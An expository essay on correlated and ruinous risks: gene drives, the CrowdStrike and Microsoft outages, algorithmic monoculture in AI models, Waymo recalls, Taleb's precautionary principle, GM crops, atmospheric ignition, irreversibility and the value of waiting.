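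Resistance is a more serious obstacle. A cell sometimes repairs the cut without the template, leaving a slightly altered sequence that the protein can no longer cut and the drive cannot convert. If the drive harms its carriers, natural selection favours animals with the resistant version. Several researchers had concluded that resistance would keep existing drives from spreading well in the wild.

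Noble and colleagues tested this conclusion in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive in wild populations* (2018), using mathematical models and measurements from drives already built in laboratories. They found that resistance would stop a drive from taking over a large population completely, but often only after it had spread widely. Even the least effective drives reported at the time were likely to be highly invasive after a small release, and could then invade other populations with very little migration between them. They warned that a drive released in a field trial meant to stay in one place might spread further. They thought self-spreading drives were best suited to goals such as malaria prevention, where people would want to affect every wild population of the target species.

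These results come from models, not releases, and they concern gene drives designed to alter a population rather than eliminate it. But the models justify caution even if they are only roughly right. If a few migrants can start a new invasion, distance from the next population is weak protection, and a drive could escape from a trial large enough to be informative.

Biologists have proposed gene drives that should stay local. A daisy-chain drive has several elements, each of which helps to copy the next. Element C copies B, and B copies A, which carries the intended change. Nothing copies C, so it becomes rarer as carriers breed with wild animals. When C runs out, B begins to disappear, and then A loses its advantage too. Adding more elements lets the change spread further. In principle, a rare rearrangement of the DNA could make the chain copy itself in a loop, turning a local drive into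 a global one, so the design has to make such accidents very unlikely.

Some gene drives, called threshold drives, spread only if carriers exceed a certain share of the population, because crosses between modified and wild animals leave fewer healthy offspring. Below that share the change tends to die out, so a few migrants are unlikely to establish it in a neighboring population. Designers can therefore partly choose how far a gene drive spreads, but limiting its reach this way costs more money because the first release must be much larger, perhaps as large as the wild population.

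### One update and 8.5 million computers

On 19 July 2024, computers at airlines, banks and hospitals around the world crashed after the American company CrowdStrike sent the same faulty file to machines running its security program, Falcon. Each machine received the file from the company, not from another machine. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call this leverage, and would call the Morris worm, which spread from machine to machine, a cascade.

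CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between the rules Falcon used to recognise signs of attack and the code that supplied their data. In February 2024 CrowdStrike had introduced a new kind of rule with 21 fields, but the code filled only 20. This did no harm for months, because every rule used in testing and in the early releases accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. One of the July rules required a particular value there. The program tried to read a twenty-first item that did not exist, went past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's tool for checking new rules did not catch the error because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

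CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, according to its *Technical Details* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices in that time. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. A fault in 8.5 million randomly chosen home computers would have reached as many machines but done much less damage. Computers running Linux or macOS were unaffected because they did not use the faulty file.

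The central channel had delivered the fault in minutes. The correction sent through it protected machines that had not yet crashed but could not easily reach those that had, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were online again.

CrowdStrike's main remedy was staged deployment. A new rule now goes first to a small group of machines, which the company watches before releasing the rule to the next group. A failure can therefore stay within the first group instead of spreading to everyone, as it could in the original system. Customers also gained more control over when they receive updates. However, staging leaves machines in the later groups without the newest protection for longer, and attackers change their methods so often that CrowdStrike sends out new rules several times a day.

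Microsoft has faced the complaint that its repairs spread too slowly. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Declares 'Code Red' After Historic Outage, Internal Memos Show* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a 24-hour failure of email and other services on 12 and 13 November 2026 that disrupted governments in Australia, Japan and the United States, along with trading firms and airlines. Microsoft blamed an undetected defect it had introduced in July. According to one memo, an urgent fix in a separate incident had taken five to six days to reach every system, and the company wanted to do this safely within an hour. Releasing updates slowly limits the damage from a faulty one but also delays urgent fixes, and engineers do not always know in advance whether an update is faulty.

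The memos also describe engineers trying to coordinate through more than 11,000 messages in 11 chats on Teams, Microsoft's messaging program, which was one of the disrupted services. The planned improvements included dividing traffic by region, which should make it easier to confine a failure to one part of the world.

CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that the consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated the cost of the Microsoft outage and other recent technology failures to the United States at more than $6 billion. Because the figure covers several events, it is better evidence of how much the country depends on computers than of what a single shared fault can cost.

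### Many copies of one decision-maker

CrowdStrike's customers noticed the fault at once because their screens turned blue. A flaw in software that makes judgements can be much harder to see. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, all five will reject only one good applicant in 100,000. If they all use the same program and it always gives the same answer about an applicant, all five will reject one in ten. Each employer makes as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes now fall on the same people, who cannot get a job with any of the five.

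Researchers call this reliance on one system "algorithmic monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposed a way to measure its effect on individuals. The measure is the rate at which every system fails the same person, divided by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the example of the five employers, the ratio is 10,000. In tests on standard datasets, systems trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people. Results for systems built from the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. A shared component is therefore a reason to check whether systems fail the same people, but it doesn't prove that they do.

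In *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan found a different problem that can arise without a sudden fault. In their mathematical model, two firms hire from the same pool, one after the other. Each can rank the applicants with its own staff or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's staff. If the firms rank separately, they often have different favourites, so the second firm has a good chance of getting its own first choice. If they share the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice. For some levels of accuracy, each firm does better by using the algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they make worse hires than if neither had used it. The model shows that this can happen, but a sufficiently accurate algorithm would leave both firms better off.

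A natural remedy is to use AI models from different companies, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree about 33% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors. But larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

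Goel and colleagues reached a similar result in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). After correcting for how often two accurate models agree just by being right, they still found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong answer may be especially tempting, or the models may agree on the right answer when the official one is wrong. Newer models have also replaced many of those in the two tests. Still, the findings are a reason not to assume that a second company's model is an independent check. If two models each err on 10% of questions, both will get 1% of the questions wrong if their errors are independent, but 5% if the second model errs on half of the questions that the first gets wrong.

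A shared flaw of this sort is already in every copy of the system when people discover it, so it does not need to spread any further. It became widespread earlier, as people installed the same system in many places, and probably nobody treated any one of those installations as dangerous.

### When one operator can stop every copy

Central control can give every machine the same fault, but it can also let someone switch the faulty function off. Waymo, a driverless-taxi company, did this twice in 2026. In April and May, some of its cars in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area drove past signs for closed ramps and into freeway construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, and began gradually restoring freeway rides in late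 July.

The problem returned, with eleven incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

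Waymo could stop all its cars from doing one kind of driving after a few incidents, before anyone was injured. No authority could do this with human drivers. Many people misread road signs, but nobody has a list of them, and stopping one doesn't stop the others.

Waymo could not repair the fault as easily. It filed two recalls in November, and Rivers reports that each appeared to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned police officers and others directing traffic by hand at junctions, and Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, before it filed the recall. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, for which Waymo still had no remedy except keeping the cars off freeways. A company that controls its cars can turn a function off without knowing why it failed, but its engineers must understand what went wrong to fix it. Waymo's corrections after the May incidents had evidently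 not been enough.

An update can also fail across a whole fleet while its maker believes the problem is solved. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the federal road-safety regulator was examining whether an earlier update had failed to make Waymo's cars wait behind school buses whose red lights were flashing. Waymo had already declared the problem fixed when most of the illegal passes took place.

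The cars may still be safer than human drivers overall. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that such figures are hard to interpret because the software and vehicles keep changing. Last year's good record partly reflects software that the cars no longer run, and a bad update could affect thousands of cars before the average crash rate showed it.

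Waymo also had an advantage that many operators lack, because its customers could manage without the function it turned off. Its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets. By contrast, a hospital that disables faulty security software can treat patients again but leaves its computers open to attack.

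## Why can one large harm be worse than many small ones?

A fault that reaches every copy of a system at once may do no more damage, on average, than many separate faults, but the average doesn't show how likely a very large loss is. Suppose a hundred towns of 10,000 people each face a 1% chance of destruction every year. If each town stands beside its own river and the rivers flood independently, the expected loss is one town, or 10,000 people, a year. If all hundred stand below the same dam, so that either every town survives or none does, the expected loss is still 10,000 people a year, but there is a 1% chance each year of losing all million people.

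With separate rivers, the chance of a year without any destruction is about 37%. The chance of losing more than five towns in a year is about 1 in 1,900, and the chance of losing all hundred is 1 in 10^200. With the single dam, the region has a 99% chance of a year without destruction and a 1% chance of losing everyone.

Each resident faces the same danger either way. A governor who mainly wanted to avoid a disaster during a one-year term might even prefer the dam. The case against the dam depends on how much the towns can help one another.

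When a river destroys one town, the other 99 can send doctors and food, and pay for rebuilding from a common fund. A fund large enough for five towns would fall short only about once in 1,900 years. Survivors can also compare the lost town with the others and perhaps find that its flood wall was older, and they still have the seed, records and skills they need to start again. If the dam fails, every town is lost, so no one in the region can send help, study what went wrong or start again. No fund within the region could cover the loss either, because the people who pay into it would die too.

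Counting deaths over a longer period makes the dam look better still. Suppose people always rebuild and resettle a lost town. Over a century, the separate rivers kill about a million people on average. The dam kills about 634,000 on average, because it has a 63% chance of failing within the century and a failure would leave no one alive to resettle the region. Yet few people would consider the dam safer, since it will probably leave the region empty.

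If the hundred towns make up one province, the rest of the country can still send help and settlers, but a disaster that strikes all of humanity leaves nobody outside to send them.

### A rule for ruinous risks

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) turned this difference into a rule for public policy. Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader known for his books on rare events, and his co-authors were a philosopher, a mathematician and two complex-systems researchers.

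The best-known version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which states should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule for a narrower set of risks. If people suspect that an action could cause severe harm worldwide, nobody should take it until scientists are nearly certain that it is safe, and its proposers have to supply the proof. The rule applies only when the harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin, a loss from which the system cannot recover. For all other risks, Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

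The two kinds of risk can be told apart by how the effects of many events add up. Some quantities have "thin tails", meaning extreme values are so rare that no single case matters much to the total. Human weight is one, since nobody weighs as much as ten average adults. Wealth has "fat tails", so one person can own more than the poorest two billion people together. Similarly, no single day could account for 99% of a year's heart attacks, but one pandemic could account for most of a century's deaths from epidemics.

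If two adults have a combined height of 4.1 metres, both are probably very tall, but if two people have a combined fortune of ten billion dollars, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. The formal definition used by Taleb and colleagues covers only distributions of the second kind, in which a very large total almost always comes from one very large item. For such a distribution, the chance that two items together exceed some huge amount is about twice the chance that a single item does.

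Connections between places can turn thin tails into fat ones, because they let a shock in one place cause shocks in many others. Taleb and colleagues give the financial crash of 2008 as their example. Economic figures had been so steady since the 1980s that economists spoke of a "great moderation", and estimates of the danger based on those figures would have been far too low.

They add that harm usually grows faster than its cause. A person who falls ten metres suffers more than ten times the injury of a one-metre fall. A coffee cup survives thousands of faint tremors, but one strong earthquake breaks it. They argue that anything fragile that still exists must respond in this way, or small shocks would already have destroyed it. They conclude that spreading pollution over many unrelated substances is safer than releasing a large amount of one.

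This explains falls and cups well, but it isn't a general law. A body that heals between injuries can survive many small shocks even if each does harm in proportion to its size. Radiation regulators generally assume that cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, in which case dividing a dose among more people doesn't reduce the number of cancers. Using many pollutants also gives chemists more substances to misjudge.

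Taleb and colleagues sum up their policy in a table with four cells.

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Thin tails | Safe | Safe, but people should calculate the risks |
| Fat tails | Safe with rigorous risk management | The precautionary principle applies |

They reject the complaint that their principle would paralyse society, because it covers only one cell. If someone objects that even crossing the road is risky, that example belongs in the top-left cell. A pedestrian's mistake kills at most a few people, and it doesn't cause pedestrians in other cities to make the same mistake. If anything, it makes them more careful.

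### Taking a small risk again and again

Taleb and colleagues' most striking claim is that a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. Suppose that each exposure carries a probability p of ruin and that the exposures are independent. The chance of surviving one is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of ruin at some point is

1 − (1 − p)^n

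If p is 1 in 10,000, the total grows as follows.

| Number of exposures | Chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

A society that took such a risk once a day would take it 10,000 times in about 27 years. Each decision might look reasonable by itself, and the person making it could point out that nothing had gone wrong so far.

The calculation depends on p staying the same. If engineers learn enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, the risks are p, p/2, p/4 and so on. The chance of ruin cannot exceed the sum of these risks, which is always less than 2p, so it stays below 1 in 5,000 however long the series continues. In general, independent risks make ruin certain in the long run only if their sum grows without limit, and even then ruin may take too long to matter. If the risk falls to p/2 on the second exposure, p/3 on the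 third and so on, ruin is eventually certain, but its chance after a million exposures is still only about 0.14%.

The formula also holds only if each exposure carries an independent risk. Often the uncertainty is instead about a fixed fact. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a new process will destroy everything the first time it is used, and that otherwise it is always harmless. The total risk over 46,000 uses is still 1 in 10,000, because only the first use carries any risk.

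Risks of ruin accumulate, so a society should consider the whole series of risks it expects to take, not only the next one. To keep the total risk below 1% over 10,000 independent exposures, for example, it would have to keep the risk from each exposure to about one in a million. Taleb and colleagues go too far when they conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

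### The trouble with infinite harm

Taleb and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on repetition. They measure harm as the total destruction over the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinity, is still infinity, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk.

If ruin counts as infinitely harmful, a one-in-ten chance of it and a one-in-a-trillion chance both have an infinite expected harm, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer the second. It also gives no reason to prefer doing nothing. Refusing a technology has dangers too, as Crookes's warning about wheat showed, and nobody can prove that the chance of those dangers ending in ruin is exactly zero.

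One repair is to choose the option with the lowest probability of ruin and consider other benefits only to break ties. This rule can rank the options, but it would let even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction justify giving up almost anything else. Another repair is to treat the loss of humanity as enormous but finite. Very small risks can then matter a great deal, but a small enough risk can still be worth taking.

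In practice, Taleb and colleagues leave out some very small risks. They treat the chance that ordinary natural variation will end life as practically zero, because the Earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years. Their principle also requires only "near-certainty" of safety. Both concessions are sensible, but they mean that probabilities still matter. Without some lower limit on probability, anyone could block any project by describing a bad enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection under the name "Pascal's mugging".

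The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote on his blog that he was sympathetic to the argument and agreed that society should treat highly correlated risks, such as asteroid impacts and world wars, differently from car crashes. But he distrusted talk of the burden of proof, because it resembles looking at only one side of a bet. One of his readers doubted that a technology's benefits must be limited if its harms can be unlimited.

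### Genetically modified crops and nuclear power

Under their principle, Taleb and colleagues would severely limit genetically modified (GM) crops, but they would let governments decide about small amounts of nuclear power by weighing costs and benefits. Scientists have studied radiation leaks and meltdowns for decades, and the damage from one plant, although possibly very large, has limits. Taleb and colleagues would invoke the principle if nuclear power grew so much that its threats were no longer local.

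They argued that GM crops cannot be kept local, because they can spread by themselves and cross with wild relatives. By 2014, almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified, so a hidden danger to health would reach nearly everyone. In traditional breeding, they said, changes start in one place and harmful ones die out there before they can spread, whereas engineers introduce a change quickly over huge areas planted with a single crop. They compared the defense that GM crops are needed to relieve hunger to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

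Biologists first objected to treating GM plants as a single category, because the plants have little in common beyond how they were made. *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole* (Tagliabue, 2015) compared two kinds of maize that survive weedkiller. Scientists made one by inserting a gene and the other by causing random mutations. Taleb and colleagues' principle would restrict only the first.

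Taleb and colleagues' answer to the biologist Trevor Charles, *Response to review by Trevor Charles* (2014), rather strengthens this objection. It cites a 2004 ranking by the American National Academy of Sciences of how likely different breeding methods are to cause unintended genetic changes. Mutation by chemicals or radiation was ranked most likely to cause them, above every form of genetic engineering. Taleb and colleagues replied that the order might differ for effects on whole organisms and ecosystems, which is possible, but they offered no ranking of their own.

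Critics also asked how a crop could ruin the world. The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics group at the University of Georgia, assumed the scenario was a single variety that replaces all others and then dies of a new disease. It answered that no plant species grows everywhere, because breeders must fit each variety to the local soil, temperature and day length. Most plant diseases are also limited to certain conditions. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, the risk writer David Ropeik complained that none of the studies of harm that Taleb and colleagues cited pointed to anything like planetary ruin.

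Taleb and colleagues anticipated objections from biologists. They said that to understand a gambler's chances at roulette, one asks a probability theorist, not the carpenter who built the wheel. This is fair if everyone agrees on what the wheel does. But whether GM maize belongs in the bottom right cell of their table depends on facts about pollen, seeds and farming, which probability theory cannot settle. A self-spreading gene drive fits their description much better than maize, which depends on farmers to plant it.

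Antibiotics show how hard it can be to decide which technologies the principle covers. Taleb and colleagues exempt antibiotics as long as their use stays local. But doctors and farmers use them worldwide, and resistant bacteria travel with people and food. The principle might therefore apply to antibiotics, though giving them up would kill a great many people.

Much more evidence on GM crops has appeared since 2014. The National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016) reviewed two decades of experience with these crops, which by then covered about 12% of the world's planted cropland. The committee found no conclusive evidence that they had caused environmental problems, and no substantiated evidence that those on sale were riskier to human health than other crops. It also warned that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

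It did find damage. In many places, weeds had evolved resistance to glyphosate, the weedkiller most GM crops were designed to survive. In India, a cotton pest called the pink bollworm had developed widespread resistance to two of the insect poisons engineered into the plants. Resistance developed slowly in the United States, where growers had to keep some ordinary plants nearby so that non-resistant insects would survive and breed.

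Later reviews reached similar conclusions. Wei and Stewart noted in *Biosafety and Ecological Assessment of Genetically Engineered and Edited Crops* (2023) that some of the predicted risks had materialised after nearly three decades of cultivation. Brookes estimated in *Genetically modified (GM) crop use 1996–2024* (2026) that GM crops had reduced the weight of pesticide used by 6.5%. Brookes works for a consultancy, and the National Academies warned that total weight is a poor guide to risk because some chemicals are much more harmful than others.

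Taleb and colleagues can rightly reply that an absence of ruin so far proves little. Even if GM crops had carried a 1% chance of worldwide ruin every year since 1996, the world would have had about a 74% chance of reaching 2026 without it. The way the crops do harm is more useful evidence. Resistance has built up over years, mostly where farmers relied on one chemical or skipped the precautions, and other farmers have been able to learn from it. This counts against treating today's GM crops as a risk of ruin, but it is much less informative about an organism that engineers might one day design to spread in the wild.

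### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the atmosphere?

Physicists planning the first atomic bomb in 1942 faced a suspected risk of total loss. At a meeting in Berkeley, California, Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might heat the air enough to make nitrogen nuclei fuse. The fusion would release more heat, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, recount that Hans Bethe, who later led the project's theorists, estimated the probability as very low. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Robert Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, another of the project's leaders, and they agreed that the project needed more experiments.

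The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so that risk meant an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the Second World War killed on an average day. If Buck's account is right, Compton's limit makes sense only if he thought losing everyone would be far worse than the sum of the deaths.

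The first test went ahead in July 1945. A year later, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the theoretical case for safety in a secret report. A fusion reaction can spread only if it heats the surrounding air faster than the air loses heat. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily. Even so, the hot nuclei would pass energy to electrons, which would give it off as X-rays, and the X-rays would escape because air is transparent to them. At every temperature, the air lost more energy than it gained. The ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at its lowest, but only at more than 100 billion degrees, while bombs heat the air to a few million.

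The argument was good, but good arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader should put the risk at about a thousand times the report's figure. Most of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so calculating the report's figure more precisely would barely change the total.

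The possibility that a risk estimate rests on a flawed argument matters mainly when the estimate is very low and the stakes are very high. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a physicist's spoken estimate that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 1 in 10^40, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

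Bomb designers soon made a serious mistake of this kind. In March 1954, the Los Alamos laboratory expected a test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, because the designers had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The designers understood the physics and knew the stakes were high, but their estimate was still wrong by a factor of about two to four. An error of that size in the safety factor would have mattered a great deal if a bomb could have reached the dangerous temperatures.

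Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their reasoning would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of a way a falling pencil could destroy the world, so keeping hold of it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. The nitrogen case was different because Teller had described a mechanism. They also held that the danger from a flawed argument shrinks when scientists find a second, independent argument.

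The best such argument about the atmosphere came from measurement. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee built an accelerator to find out how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. Its experimenters found that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed, so the real margin of safety was wider.

The Earth has also survived some 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but this is weaker evidence. If a test had set the air on fire, nobody would be alive to record it, so survivors would see a clean record whether they had been safe or lucky. Early tests also provided little evidence about the much larger bombs that followed. The accelerator experiments had neither weakness, and a surprising result would have harmed nobody. Oppenheimer and Compton had agreed in 1942 that more experiments were necessary, but the accelerator measurements came several years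 after the first bomb exploded.

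## What changes when an effect cannot be undone?

Oppenheimer and Compton wanted more experiments because nobody could have corrected a mistake about the atmosphere afterwards. Few decisions are that final, yet people call many effects irreversible. In *Irreversibility*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2010) observed that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward. A burnt dinner is gone for good, but the cook can make another. The word is more useful for effects that leave people with fewer choices later, or that destroy something unique, such as a species.

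An effect is physically irreversible if nobody knows how to restore the earlier state. Nobody can revive the dead or bring back the moa. Many other effects that seem permanent can be reversed, but at great expense. For example, companies can remove carbon dioxide from the air, but it costs hundreds of dollars a tonne. At $500 a tonne, removing one year's emissions of about 40 billion tonnes would cost $20 trillion, or about a sixth of the world's annual economic output.

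Economic irreversibility means that people could change course but would lose most of what they had spent. The OECD gives the example of a fishing fleet. A trawler has little use except fishing, so a country that has built too many cannot get its money back by using them for something else.

An effect is politically irreversible if people have the means to undo it but cannot agree to do so. In 1955, 83% of Swedish voters rejected a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Parliament approved the switch anyway in 1963, and it took place in September 1967. By then the authorities had spent four years preparing, and bus companies had replaced or rebuilt thousands of buses whose doors were on the wrong side. The switch would have cost less in 1920, when Sweden had few cars, and would cost far more now.

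All three kinds are therefore matters of degree, depending on the cost and time a reversal would take, and death and extinction are the most extreme cases. Assessors usually learn more by asking what a reversal would cost, how long it would take and who would have to agree than by asking whether an effect is reversible.

### The ozone layer and "forever chemicals"

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 because the gases were stable, nonflammable and nontoxic. That stability let them drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of the sun's ultraviolet light. Chemists predicted the damage in 1974, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments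 agreed in Montreal in 1987 to cut production.

The ozone layer recovers on its own as chlorine declines, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone. Recovery is slow because the gases already in the air last so long. One of the most common, CFC-12, has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so about 37% of it remains after a century. In a 2022 assessment for the UN, scientists projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. The ozone hole took about a decade to open and will probably take about eight decades to close. Its closing will not restore the health of people who developed skin cancer in the meantime.

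PFAS are a family of thousands of chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Their carbon-fluorine bonds are among the strongest in organic chemistry, and no known natural process breaks down the most stable PFAS at a useful rate. If every factory stopped making them, the amount in the environment would stop growing but would hardly shrink.

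The effect on people is easier to reverse than the effect on rivers and soil. The main American manufacturer of one of these chemicals, PFOS, began phasing it out in 2000, and the average level in Americans' blood fell by more than 85% between 1999 and 2018. The body slowly excretes PFOS, but the molecules then return to the water. Engineers can filter them out and destroy them, but Minnesota's pollution agency estimated in 2023 that removing a pound of PFAS from municipal wastewater and destroying it costs between $2.7 million and $18 million, compared with $50 to $1,000 to buy a pound.

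Ozone-depleting chemicals and PFAS are both persistent and have spread around the world. The ozone layer can recover because governments only had to stop the emissions that damaged it, but stopping PFAS emissions does not remove the PFAS already in the environment.

### What it is worth to wait

If an action is hard to undo and people expect to learn more about it, they have a reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher (1974) showed this in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for wild land that a country could develop but never restore. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. In both results, waiting can be better even for someone who doesn't mind risk and cares only about the average outcome.

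Suppose a region is considering a dam that would operate for two periods. With probability 0.6 the dam yields a gain of 100 in each period, and with probability 0.4 it causes a loss of 120 in each. A survey of the river during the first period will show which is true, whether or not anyone has built the dam. The expected result for one period without that knowledge is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12

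After the survey, the region can build if the results are good and decline to build if they are bad, so the second period has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 = 60. The table compares the region's choices.

| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, with no way to stop | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Wait for the survey, then decide | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Build now, and stop at no cost if the news is bad | 12 | 60 | 72 |
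| Wait without a survey, then build | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Waiting for the survey is worth more than twice as much as building the permanent dam now, which is worth 24. An official who compared building now only with never building would still approve the dam, because 24 is more than zero. But if the region could remove the dam for free, it should build at once, because it would collect the first period's income and still avoid the later losses.

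Real dams cost something to remove. If removal costs c, and the region pays it only when the news is bad, building now is worth 72 − 0.4c. Waiting is worth 60, so it is the better choice whenever removal costs more than 30, even though the dam isn't permanent. That threshold is less than a third of what the dam earns in one good period.

Economists measure the benefit of waiting in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains how the two are related. The "quasi-option value" of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of learning to someone who has already chosen to preserve the valley for now. In the example it is 48, because waiting is worth 60 with the survey and 12 without it. The option value used by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck is the net advantage of waiting over building at once, which here is 60 − 24 = 36. The two values differ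 by 12, the income the region gives up by leaving the valley alone for one period.

Without the survey, building now is worth 24 and building later is worth 12, so waiting loses 12 and gains nothing. If the expected result were negative, the region should not build at all. Waiting is not the best choice in either case, which counts against governments that postpone a decision without paying for research.

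Sometimes the only way to learn what a dam will do is to build one. The region could then start with a dam a tenth of the size, which is worth 1.2 in the first period. If it succeeds, the region builds the rest and earns 100 in the second period. If it fails, the region is left with a loss of 12. The expected total is 1.2 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 12 = 56.4, nearly as good as a free survey. This assumes that a small dam is a fair guide to a large one and that its damage stays small too.

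### Safety through trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought societies had become safe largely through trials of this kind. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he attacked the idea that nobody should try anything until it has been proved safe. He argued that people learn what is safe mostly by trying things, so a society that forbids a trial also gives up what it would have learned. It may give up protection as well, because the same activity often both causes and prevents harm. A run strains the heart for an hour, for example, but regular running makes a heart attack less likely.

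Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, guarding against particular dangers in advance, with resilience, the ability to cope with whatever happens. He thought anticipation worked well when people could predict a danger and knew what to do about it. Otherwise, he argued, they would spend heavily on dangers that never came and have less money and knowledge to deal with the ones that did.

The history of air travel supports his argument. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean within three months of each other. Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and varied the pressure until the metal split, which showed that repeated flights weakened the metal. Manufacturers in other countries used the findings. Between 1968 and 1977, about one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide. By 2018–22, the rate had fallen to about one death for every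 13.7 million boardings.

Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody would be left to learn from the error. People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it before anything like it had happened. He also thought their habits would mislead them, because they had formed those habits by dealing with earthquakes, epidemics and industrial accidents, all of which humanity survived.

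In the dam example, Wildavsky's opponent wants to wait. Wildavsky can reply that waiting teaches nothing, so building now is worth 24 and building later only 12. But his reply depends on the loss being 120. If the loss were 10,000, the dam would have an expected result of −3,940 in each period, and the region should not build it. A trial at a tenth of the size would also have a negative expected total, −734. A trial at a thousandth of the size would be worth about 52, provided it stayed that small, though a trial of a self-spreading organism such as a gene drive might not.

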